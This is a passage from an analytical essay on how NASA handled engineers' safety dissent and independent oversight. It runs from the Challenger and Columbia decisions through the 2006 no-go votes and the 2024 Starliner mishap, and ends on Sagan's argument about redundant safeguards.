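NASA discounted another contractor's doubts the next morning. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, was worried that ice on the launch tower might hit the vehicle. Its representative told Aldrich directly that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this to mean a small extra risk, not an objection, and went ahead. The commission found Rockwell's wording ambiguous, but criticised NASA for apparently expecting the company to prove that the launch was unsafe. Ice did not cause the accident, but the episode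 suggests that an equally cautious warning from Thiokol's engineers might not have stopped the launch even if it had reached Aldrich.

### The silent safety programme

NASA had safety, reliability and quality engineers whose job was to catch problems like this. In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the Rogers Commission noted that after many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned them. Nobody had invited any of them to the telephone conference, and none sat on the team that managed the countdown.

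At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety staff answered to the managers who prepared shuttles for launch. NASA's chief engineer, based at headquarters, had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20. But only two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth. Marshall had cut its safety staff while the number of flights rose.

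These people had also failed at work that required neither courage nor a place on the call. They had not plotted O-ring damage over time. Wiley Bunn, who headed the Marshall office, said that his staff had not put the data together properly and that when you do, it "just jumps off the page at you". Their records continued to list the field joint as having a backup until five weeks after the accident. In 1983 the safety director in Houston had himself proposed cutting back the problem reports that Marshall sent to Level II, to streamline the system.

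The commission concluded that NASA had put its safety offices under the organisations they were supposed to check. The criticism is sound but does not explain all of these failures. Plotting 24 flights on a graph would have taken an afternoon, and there is no sign that a superior forbade it. Staff shortages and a belief that shuttle flights had become routine probably explain more of the neglect.

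### Feynman's two estimates

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman compared NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose one.

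A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA's managers replied that a vehicle with people aboard was necessarily much more reliable, which assumed what they needed to show.

Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The engineers' estimate of the risk implied about a 22 per cent chance of at least one loss by then, while the managers' implied about 1 in 4,000. One accident cannot establish a failure rate, but this one made the managers' estimate very hard to believe.

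The division between engineers and managers was somewhat less neat than people who quote Feynman tend to suggest. When he asked about the shuttle's main engines, engineers at Marshall estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure and NASA management 1 in 100,000, but engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. People who built or sold the engines seem to have been more optimistic, whether or not they were engineers.

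Feynman also objected to how NASA had reasoned about the rings. Officials said there was a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. He compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The beam is not supposed to crack at all, so the engineers have misunderstood something, and the next crack may be deeper.

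### Vaughan's account

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, took up the case because she wanted to study an organisation that broke its own rules. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she said the commission's report had made it look like the work of "amoral, calculating managers". Then she read the original documents and transcripts. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she said she realised she had "made a tremendous mistake", because the actions she had thought were violations followed NASA's rules.

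Her explanation, published as a book in 1996, is that engineers and managers had together come to see damaged rings as normal, which she called the *normalisation of deviance*. When gas first burned a ring in 1981, to a depth of 0.053 inches, the damage was a surprise. Engineers later calculated that the damage could reach at most 0.090 inches and found in a test that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. Further damage within that limit was then considered expected. Later tests raised the tolerable depth to 0.125 inches.

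Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why each step seemed sensible to the people who took it. A flight with little or no damage often followed one with damage, which suggested a repair had worked. The cold of January 1985 was so unusual for Florida that nobody expected it again soon. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to show the machine was behaving as predicted.

Vaughan also argues that pressure to fly on schedule influenced decisions without anyone choosing to risk the crew. Her later article, *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024), traces this pressure to how NASA won approval for the shuttle, which was by promising Congress that frequent flights would nearly pay for it. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to investigate problems that might be harmless.

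Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organisation's divisions and dependence on other people's analysis can hide how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything. The commission's records contain an example. In February 1985, after the cold flight, Marshall's managers saw an 18-page analysis with the conclusion that low temperature made leaks more likely. By the time this reached Level I, it was a single chart with the risk described as acceptable and no mention of temperature.

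The objectors' own behaviour supports Vaughan, because it does not fit the popular story of cautious engineers and reckless managers. Boisjoly told the commission that one of his charts that night set out the reasons for continuing to fly, and that he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions. In December 1985 McDonald had signed a letter asking Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. His colleague Brian Russell, who had proposed the letter, told the commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it".

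Vaughan goes too far if she means that nobody broke a rule. Mulloy's office was required to report the launch constraint to Level II and did not. Her theory also explains the years of flying with damaged rings better than it explains the last evening, when the Thiokol engineers who spoke up no longer thought the risk normal. She would answer that NASA and Thiokol settled technical disputes with numbers, and that the engineers offered observations and concern. This is largely true, but the engineers also had the spring-back tests, and Lund changed his mind in a half-hour meeting with his boss after the customer had called Thiokol's advice appalling. The commission concluded that Thiokol reversed itself to please a major customer, which seems to explain Lund's change of mind at least as well as Vaughan's theory does.

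### What to change on the organisation chart

The two accounts lead to different advice about safety staff. If the commission was right, NASA should have funded them separately and made them independent of the managers they checked. The commission recommended a safety office whose head reported to NASA's administrator. A safety officer in such an office could have joined the call and then telephoned Aldrich without Reinartz's permission, and could have reported the launch constraint the previous July.

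Vaughan's account suggests this was necessary but not enough. A safety officer placed elsewhere in the hierarchy would still have learned about the rings from the engineers and managers who had decided that the damage was acceptable. NASA already had an independent safety panel, but it visited only occasionally, and the commission found no sign that it had ever examined the booster joints. In her view, safety staff also need the money and expertise to run their own tests, and NASA needs a schedule that leaves time to investigate ambiguous problems. Over the years before it lost Columbia in 2003, NASA had grown used to another kind of damage, which suggests that she was right to expect the pattern to survive a reorganisation.

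On the night of 27 January, though, a fairly small change might have stopped the launch. Hardy had said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so the engineers only had to keep their own managers from withdrawing it. An independent person in the room in Utah could have done that, if they had the right to tell the others on the call that the engineers still disagreed.

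## Columbia and the case for independent engineers

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA engineers asked their managers for a photograph, a much smaller request than cancelling a launch. On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam about two feet long broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to NASA (2013). Columbia stayed in orbit for 16 days. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

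Engineers reviewing the launch film noticed the foam strike the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of where it hit. One camera that might have helped was out of focus because NASA had not maintained its lens. The American military could photograph a shuttle in orbit, and NASA had an agreement with it for this. Whether NASA got photographs of Columbia depended on who could request them, and from whom.

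### Three requests for a photograph

Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran shuttle operations, formed a Debris Assessment Team to analyse the strike. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance co-chaired it. Managers never made it a "Tiger Team", NASA's label for an official troubleshooting group, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) found no manager who appeared to "own" its work. The team had to send its results to the Mission Evaluation Room, which gave engineering advice during flights and reported to the Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham. Neither body gave the engineers any direction beyond a deadline.

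A request for pictures had to go up through the same two groups to a flight dynamics officer in Mission Control, who would then ask the military, but none of the three requests started that way.

| Who asked | Whom they asked | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, head of the group that reviewed launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | 17 January | Hale telephoned a military representative on 22 January |
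| Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | 21 January | Austin telephoned another military office, saying he only wanted information |
| Rocha, for the Debris Assessment Team | Paul Shack, a manager in NASA's engineering directorate in Houston | 21 January | Shack replied the next day that the shuttle programme was not asking for outside help |

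Hale knew the procedure and had the security clearance, but he first called an officer who did not handle such requests. He then asked Mission Control to make an official request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* reconstructs what probably happened next. Austin told Ham about the calls, and Ham asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. They all said no, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled the request at 8.30 that morning, within 90 minutes of making it. A liaison officer later asked the military to help NASA keep to "official channels".

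The engineers took this as a refusal of their own request, although Ham was mostly responding to Hale's and Austin's calls. According to a later NASA presentation, "crazy rumors started". A manager had told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need", but when investigators asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. To get the pictures, the engineers had to show that the wing was dangerously damaged, which they couldn't determine without the pictures. Managers had also expected engineers to prove the danger before Challenger's last launch, but this time they also kept them from getting the evidence.

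In an e-mail he drafted that afternoon, which CBS News quoted after NASA released it, Rocha called the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He also mentioned the posters around NASA that told employees to speak up if something was unsafe. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the request through her own superiors. Rocha declined because he thought the programme's managers would still have to agree. Conte still raised it with a flight director, who made enquiries and declared it "a dead issue".

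Rocha never sent the e-mail that has become the best-known detail of the case, but he had already raised his concerns in other ways. On 19 January he asked whether the crew would inspect the wing, and received no answer. He also sent the team's request in writing and telephoned Shack about the refusal. Much of the draft e-mail covered what Shack already knew. Its most useful line was probably a request to see Shack's boss, the director of engineering, before Ham's next meeting, since the director could have approached the programme's managers as a colleague of similar rank.

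### Why Crater was reassuring

Crater was a formula that Boeing used to estimate how deeply debris would dig into the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Engineers had calibrated it with pieces of about 3 cubic inches. The team estimated the foam's size at up to 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as large, though the board later reduced this to 400 times. The analyst who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it here. Nobody consulted Boeing's more experienced analysts in California, who had just handed this work over to colleagues in Houston.

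Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium beneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests and because it did not account for a tough layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true, but the tests had used small pieces of foam, and Boeing's own briefing slide gave a reason large ones might behave differently. Soft foam needs a lot of energy to break a tile's hard coating, but can do significant damage once it is through. Crater could therefore overestimate the damage from a small piece that barely broke the coating and still underestimate the damage from one the size of a large picnic cooler. According to the slide's title, the test data indicated "conservatism", and the difference in size appeared at the bottom.

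The front edge of the wing, where the foam struck, had panels of reinforced carbon instead of tiles. A similar formula, calibrated with ice in 1984, implied that debris hitting a panel at more than 15 degrees would break through. One of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not break through. NASA had never tested the panels with a large piece of foam.

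The engineers themselves had played down the worrying results, and on 24 January they reported that their analysis did not show a threat to the crew's safe return. Two days later Rocha accepted the last part of the analysis and told his managers the same. The managers therefore did not simply ignore engineers who knew the wing had a hole in it. But the team had also stressed how uncertain the analysis was, and most of its members still wanted the pictures.

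### The Mission Management Team

NASA's rules required Ham's team to meet every day during a flight, but it met five times in 16 days. On 21 January she told the team that the foam was "not really a factor during the flight" because they could do little about any damage. She was more interested in why NASA had kept flying after foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster in October 2002. She read the justification and wrote to her boss that the "rationale was lousy then and still is".

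Ham was right about that, but the rationale mattered mainly for the next flight. She was due to help manage that flight, and NASA would have to delay it if the rationale failed. Headquarters wanted to launch a major section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004 and had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date.

She kept asking about the foam after the cancellation. On 22 January, she asked whether its low density meant it could never endanger the shuttle. Austin replied "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas. But managers relied more on Calvin Schomburg, an engineer who expected a few damaged tiles that NASA could replace after landing. Schomburg knew tiles well but was not an expert on the carbon panels.

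On 24 January the Debris Assessment Team briefed the Mission Evaluation Room for 40 minutes, and so many engineers came that some had to stand in the corridor. Don McCormack, the room's manager, then gave Ham's team a three-minute version without the charts. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty in all this". Ham asked whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the foam strike.

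Elsewhere at NASA, unfavourable findings also reached fewer people than favourable ones. Robert Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at the Langley Research Center in Virginia, arranged simulations of a landing with two flat tyres, in case heat had entered the wheel well. He sent his favourable results to a wide group in Houston, including Rocha, but sent the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers.

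### Safety staff on the programme's budget

Safety representatives attended the meetings of the Debris Assessment Team, the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team, but hardly questioned anything. On 28 January someone asked the safety desk whether any safety staff had taken part in judging the strike harmless, and was told that one had and that he agreed with the analysis.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed much of this passivity to funding. NASA's centres had their own safety offices, but the shuttle programme paid for most of their work on the shuttle, so the programme's budget determined how much safety it could "buy". One official in Houston held four safety roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and ran a pre-launch review that partly covered his own work. The programme manager's own safety staff consisted of one person.

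After Challenger, the Rogers Commission asked for a head of safety with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA. NASA created the post in 1986 but did not give it that authority. Congress's audit agency warned in 1990 that the centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they checked, and NASA still had not changed this by 2003. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that Hal Gehman, the board's chairman, described the organisational cause of the accident as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances".

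The board argued convincingly that safety staff could not do detailed analysis of their own, so they could only approve the programme's conclusions or dispute them in a meeting with people who had more data. The board did not identify any safety officer who kept quiet about the foam to protect a budget.

### The proposed engineering authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* therefore called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority, not just better-funded inspectors (R7.5-1). The authority would own the shuttle's technical requirements, as engineers did in the Navy's submarine programmes. A separate recommendation would have put all the shuttle's safety staff under the safety office at headquarters.

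Only the authority would be able to grant waivers of technical standards, which the shuttle programme had been granting itself. The programme listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The shuttle's basic requirements also ruled out debris, yet foam may have come off on every flight. Engineers outside the programme would have had more reason to ask why NASA kept flying without meeting this requirement.

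The authority would be responsible for the hazard reports, look for trends and study dangers to the shuttle as a whole. Foam fell from a tank managed in Alabama onto an orbiter managed in Texas, and since 2001 the programme had not required Boeing to analyse dangers that involved separately managed parts. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about one in ten of the flights with usable pictures. NASA found two of these cases only after the board told it to look again.

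The authority would decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA had given that label to every earlier known loss of foam from this part of the tank. After the October strike, managers who were also responsible for the launch schedule called it an "action" instead. The deadline for explaining it fell after the next launch, and they later moved it to after Columbia's. NASA's rules required it to resolve serious problems before flying again, so the milder label protected the schedule.

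The authority would verify independently that the shuttle was ready to fly. After the October strike, managers at the review for the next launch had accepted the rationale that Ham called lousy, and nobody discussed the strike at Columbia's own review. NASA's safety office already signed the certificate of readiness for each flight, so another signature would have achieved little unless the signers could do their own analysis.

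Headquarters would pay for the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This was meant to end the practice of buying safety, in which engineers depended on the programme for their pay. But headquarters was itself pressing for the February 2004 launch date.

The authority would also write the technical standards and approve the terms on which NASA could recertify the shuttle to fly beyond 2010.

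### Whether an independent engineer would have got the pictures

Rocha already reported outside the shuttle programme's chain of command, to the engineering directorate in Houston. His team sent its request for pictures through the directorate partly because it felt more comfortable doing so. This weakened the request, because the programme's managers saw it as something engineers would like to have rather than an operational need. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, was also outside the programme and, like Rocha, had no binding authority over its managers. When a colleague raised the subject of pictures with him on 22 January, he deferred to the managers.

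Most of the powers in R7.5-1 apply before a launch, and none would have let an engineer order pictures from the military. But Ham cancelled the request after failing to find anyone with a "requirement" for it. An authority that wrote NASA's technical requirements could have supplied that requirement, and Rocha could have called the authority without going over his managers' heads. That would probably have been enough, if the engineer who answered also wanted the pictures.

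It is less certain that an independent engineer would have been worried enough to stop Columbia from launching. The board found no record of growing alarm about foam comparable to the record Thiokol's engineers left about the O-rings. If the authority had called the October strike an anomaly, NASA would have had to deal with it before the next launch. But NASA had called earlier cases anomalies and closed them after small corrections that did not stop the foam loss.

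The board's Recommendation R6.3-2 offered a simpler way to get pictures, by making it a standard requirement to photograph every shuttle in orbit. Nobody would then have to prove a need or risk annoying a manager. For this particular failure it was a better solution than any new office, but it would not help engineers who needed another kind of evidence about a danger NASA had not yet thought of.

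### Whether anyone could have saved the crew

Ham and Schomburg both believed, without any study to support it, that nothing could be done about serious damage, so pictures seemed pointless. After several NASA officials repeated this belief to investigators, the board told NASA to check whether it was true. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *STS-107 In-Flight Options Assessment* (2003) explains that NASA was to assume that managers recognised the damage early and quickly decided to attempt a repair or rescue, "with no regard to risk".

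Columbia did not have enough fuel to reach the space station, according to PBS's *Space Shuttle Rescue Scenarios*. Its crew could have tried to fill a hole in the wing with scraps of metal, held in place by a bag of water that would freeze. Even then, the plan was for them to parachute out at 35,000 feet because the wing might collapse on landing, Today reported. NASA rated the repair "high risk".

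A rescue by another shuttle looked more promising. Atlantis was due to launch on 1 March, but crews working around the clock could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's astronauts could have lasted until the morning of 15 February if they had rested as much as possible. They would then have run out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from their air. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this plan "challenging but feasible". It would have exposed four more astronauts to the risk of another foam strike.

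To have a realistic chance of rescuing the crew, NASA had to be certain of the damage before 22 January. Its study assumed that managers asked for pictures by 18 January, found them inconclusive and sent astronauts outside to inspect the wing on the 20th. Only Page's request, on the 17th, was early enough for this timetable. Rocha and White asked on the 21st. Atlantis could have launched as early as five days before Columbia's canisters ran out, which might have allowed for a short delay, but the crew would have kept using canisters at the normal rate during that delay. The five days that passed before Hale called the military may therefore have mattered as much as Ham's decision to cancel the request.

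Spaceflight Now's *Columbia rescue mission feasible, but unlikely* (2003) gave both plans "virtually no chance" in reality, partly because the study assumed conclusive proof of a hole in the wing. According to the article, an inspection by astronauts was more likely to provide that proof than satellite pictures. The low odds fairly reflect what NASA's managers would have done in January 2003, but they were a poor reason not to look at the wing. Turning Columbia so that a camera could see it would have interrupted some experiments, but even a small chance of saving seven people justified that.

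## NASA's technical authorities from 2003 to 2026

NASA announced its first group of independent engineers, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC), in July 2003, a month before the Columbia board published its report. The NESC was based at the Langley Research Center in Virginia. It could run its own tests on any programme's hardware, and anyone at NASA could ask it to look at a problem. Its first director, Ralph Roe, had managed the shuttle's vehicle engineering office during Columbia's last flight.

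The NESC gave NASA a source of technical evidence outside its programmes, but it could not make a programme wait for that evidence. While NASA prepared to fly the shuttle again, it built more than 20 computer models to predict how debris would break off, where it would go and what damage it would do. Roe formally asked for a pause to evaluate the models. Seven members of a panel that checked NASA's response to the Columbia board wrote that the request was ignored, although the NESC and others later carried out limited reviews (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*).

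### From warrants to three authorities

Early in 2005, in response to the board's recommendation R7.5-1, NASA gave its chief engineer an "independent technical authority", which he delegated by written warrant to senior engineers. Some warrant holders were responsible for a subject, such as structures, and others for a whole vehicle. They controlled requirements and could grant or refuse waivers, as the board had wanted, but there were few of them, and they relied on engineers in other departments to tell them what was happening.

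Managers could also get around an engineer's power to refuse a waiver by recording the shortfall as something else. Crippen and colleagues found that the shuttle programme was reluctant to add more waivers because it had been criticised so much for those it already had. The fuel tank project instead listed the gaps in its certification in a "Verification Limitations Document", and said that this made waivers unnecessary.

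Michael Griffin, an aerospace engineer, became NASA's administrator in April 2005 and replaced the warrants within about a year. His system gave technical authority to the engineering departments of NASA's centres, which already had staff and laboratories. But most of the departments' work still came from the programmes, so they were less independent of the programmes than the warrant holders had been.

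NASA now has three technical authorities, headed by the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer. Each has representatives at the centres, and NASA funds their technical authority work separately from programme budgets. Before a programme takes a risk with people's lives, the relevant technical authority must concur, the safety organisation must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people exposed to it, or their representative, must consent. The programme manager then formally accepts the risk.

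If they disagree, NASA's rules for space programmes provide for a formal dissent:

1. The objector decides whether the matter is serious enough for higher managers to review. Someone who disagrees but is willing to support the decision does not start a formal dissent.
2. The two sides write a joint memo setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends.
3. The memo goes to the next level up in both the programme's chain and the technical authority's.
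4. If the dispute continues, it goes up level by level, as far as the administrator if necessary.
5. Whoever settles it records the decision and the reasons and gives them to the objector.

The administrator can end a dispute by overruling the technical authority, but a programme manager cannot. While a dispute is unresolved, the manager may continue at risk after telling the next level up. This procedure would have suited Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who wrote an e-mail about Columbia but never sent it.

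### The "no go" votes of 2006

In July 2005, on the first flight after the Columbia accident, a one-pound piece of foam broke off Discovery's fuel tank. NASA removed the ramp it had come from. The most worrying foam left was on 37 "ice/frost ramps", which stopped ice from forming on metal brackets outside the tank. Engineers cut up the foam on another tank and found cracks under the thick layers. They did not know why such cracks had not caused larger foam losses in flight. They had tested a new ramp design in a wind tunnel, but it did worse than the old one.

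Part of the dispute was about which limit on debris weight to use. *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (Bergin, 2006) quotes the findings of a safety review panel at the Marshall Space Flight Center. Lockheed Martin, which made the tank, had compared past foam losses with a "maximum expected" debris weight. The panel objected that this limit was based on how well the foam could be made rather than on what the shuttle could survive.

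| Piece of foam | Weight |
|---|---|
| Panel's rough idea of the safe limit, not yet properly defined | 0.004 lb (2 g) |
| Lockheed Martin's "maximum expected" piece | 0.08 lb (36 g) |
| Largest known loss from an ice/frost ramp | 0.09 lb (41 g) |
| Marshall engineers' estimate of the possible loss | 0.23 lb (103 g) |
| Piece that hit Columbia | 1.67 lb (757 g) |

The danger depended on when the foam came off and where it hit, as well as on its weight. But the panel was right that a tank could meet every limit in Lockheed Martin's analysis and still shed foam that could destroy a shuttle.

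NASA classed the ramps as "probable/catastrophic", which made the risk too high for the programme manager, Wayne Hale, to accept alone. Hale had helped to choose this rating, and *Hale says no pressure due to 2010 shuttle deadline* (Harwood, 2006) reports that he did so mainly to get the issue to people senior enough to deal with it.

At a two-day review on 16 and 17 June 2006, before Discovery's STS-121 flight, NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both voted "no go". On the certificate of flight readiness, they crossed out the printed statement that they concurred with the mission. Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle" (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). Both added that they would not appeal against the decision by NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, to fly.

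These notes, which puzzled reporters, distinguished the risk to the shuttle from the risk to its crew. O'Connor thought that foam might damage the shuttle too badly for it to return, but he did not consider the risk to the astronauts unacceptable because they could then shelter in the space station and wait for a rescue. He also told reporters that he had voted as he did partly to make sure the decision reached Griffin, as the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported.

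Griffin gave his reasons for launching at a press conference, transcribed in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). He wanted a better ramp, but he wanted to be sure it was better. He thought NASA's models were too pessimistic because they predicted more damage than 114 flights had produced. He also thought another flight would supply data for the redesign. And he had to finish the space station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. If NASA waited, it might have to squeeze six flights into the last year. Griffin was therefore citing future schedule pressure as a reason to launch, although the Columbia board had criticised schedule pressure.

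He also rejected the word "probable". The shuttle had never been lost to an ice/frost ramp, and he had trouble believing that it probably would be in the next 16 flights. But the rating referred to about 100 flights, as Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, explains. Suppose that it meant an even chance of at least one such loss in 100 flights:

```
risk per flight                    = 1 − 0.5^(1/100)   = 0.7%
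chance of no loss in 114 flights   = 0.5^(114/100)     = 45%
chance of a loss in 16 flights     = 1 − 0.5^(16/100)  = 10%
```

The clean record was therefore weak evidence against the rating. Griffin was right that a loss in the next 16 flights was unlikely, but a 1 in 10 chance of losing a shuttle is high. He said he would want to shut the programme down if one were lost.

His argument about the crew was better. The station could support the astronauts for about 82 days, and Atlantis could be ready to fetch them in about half that time. Unlike in 2003, NASA would probably know about any damage, because it had new inspection methods. O'Connor accepted this but pointed out that NASA would have no time to change the ramps on the rescue shuttle, so a second crew would have to launch with the same foam design that had just crippled the first shuttle.

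Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely. The shuttle flew 20 more missions, the later ones with redesigned ramps, without losing another crew. That outcome was likely whichever side was right about the risk.

Scolese and O'Connor had rank, independence and a full hearing, but Griffin still overruled them. He said that "advisors advise", while the administrator has to decide. Because of their authority, Hale could not accept the risk on his own, and Griffin had to defend his decision in public. The disagreement was not simply between engineers and managers. The project office for the tank voted to fly, while engineers from three NASA centres called the risk unacceptable.

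### Starliner's launch

After the shuttle retired, NASA paid companies to carry its astronauts. In 2014 it gave fixed-price contracts to SpaceX and Boeing, so that it would still have one spacecraft if the other could not fly. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Aerospace America quotes Jared Isaacman, now NASA's administrator, as saying that NASA and Boeing investigated but often stopped before they found the underlying cause.

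Starliner took off on 5 June 2024 with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a planned stay of 8 to 14 days at the station. Tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", according to its later investigation, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). The capsule was also supposed to be able to leave orbit after any two propulsion failures, but SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists among the report's findings that it could not. The flaw dated from early in development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the 2024 launch.

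One reason may be that the launch always seemed close, which makes it hard to start a long series of tests. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date.

Five thrusters cut out as Starliner approached the station, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. The crew and Mission Control recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked.

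### Bringing Starliner home empty

NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing over whether Wilmore and Williams could return in Starliner. Ground tests showed that a Teflon part in the thrusters swelled when heated and restricted propellant flow. Engineers could not predict how much use the thrusters could withstand on the return flight. Boeing said publicly that it was confident in the capsule.

In mid-August Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, said that he was "hyper-focused" on combating "organizational silence", according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). Officials responded to rumours of formal dissents by saying that there was no decision yet to dissent from. That was correct, but it means the procedure gives an objector little help while managers are still deciding. Starliner's management meetings had no published agenda, and people felt that they had to attend every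 one in case it settled the crew's return.

On 24 August NASA decided to leave the astronauts on the station and bring the capsule back without them. Officials called the decision unanimous. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, said there had been some tension, but it wasn't "a yelling screaming kind of meeting".

NASA's investigators, who interviewed 66 people, later heard a different account of the summer. They finished their report in November 2025, and NASA released it on 19 February 2026. One person told them, "There was yelling in meetings." Another described "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". According to a passage quoted in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026), the technical authorities, the station programme and the flight operations staff felt that their input was "undervalued or ignored". People thought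 that the commercial crew programme's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone. One interviewee recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother?" The investigators called the result "organizational silence", which DeLoach had said he was fighting.

Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had described the same reversal in 1986. NASA and Boeing had little trust in each other. People suspected others of sharing data selectively, and some had their questions dismissed as "too detailed" or "out of scope", according to the Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*. NASA teams outside the commercial crew programme felt shut out, while people in the programme felt overwhelmed by those teams' demands.

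Interviews are better evidence of how people felt than of whether their technical arguments deserved more attention. The report also says relations improved later in the mission, after Boeing changed some of its key people, so Stich may have been describing the later meetings accurately.

The technical authorities eventually got their way, but only after someone above the programme stepped in. According to the report, it took "governance intervention" to secure more analysis before the final decision. Their warning was easier to heed than one about Columbia would have been, because the astronauts were safe on the station, engineers had two months for tests, and SpaceX could bring the pair home. Even so, Wilmore and Williams stayed in space for nine months, and two other astronauts lost their seats on SpaceX's next flight.

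Starliner landed safely without its crew in September, and officials said that none of its problems would have stopped the crew from getting home. But a thruster on the crew capsule failed during the descent, leaving only one that could push it in the same direction. The investigators wrote that a crew would have died if that one had failed too. The failed thruster was of a different design from those NASA and Boeing had argued about all summer.

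The report recommended classifying the flight as a "Type A mishap", NASA's most serious category, and Isaacman agreed. The category includes the loss of Challenger and Columbia, but also any accident costing at least $2 million and some losses of control in flight. Isaacman put the cost at about a hundred times that threshold, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). A member of NASA's outside safety panel said that declaring a mishap or a close call soon after docking in June 2024 would have made it much clearer who was to decide about the crew.

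Isaacman blamed NASA as well as Boeing. In a statement republished by NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026), he said NASA had let its wish for two spacecraft influence engineering decisions. He had flown twice on SpaceX's capsule and was criticising his predecessors, but the investigators had finished their work before he took office.

### Whether more checkers mean more checking

For years, Boeing, the commercial crew programme and NASA's technical authorities missed the flaw in Starliner's ability to leave orbit. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear sites, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan offers an explanation for such failures. Engineers add backups because two independent safeguards should rarely fail together. Sagan argues that an extra safeguard can backfire in three ways. It can introduce a new fault, as when a metal plate added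 for safety broke loose in the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966 and blocked the coolant. People may neglect a job because they assume someone else is doing it. And people who feel better protected may take bigger risks.

Suppose an inspector working alone catches 90 per cent of faults. Adding a second inspector who is equally careful and fully independent would reduce the share that escapes from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 65 per cent, about 12 per cent escape, which is worse than having one inspector.

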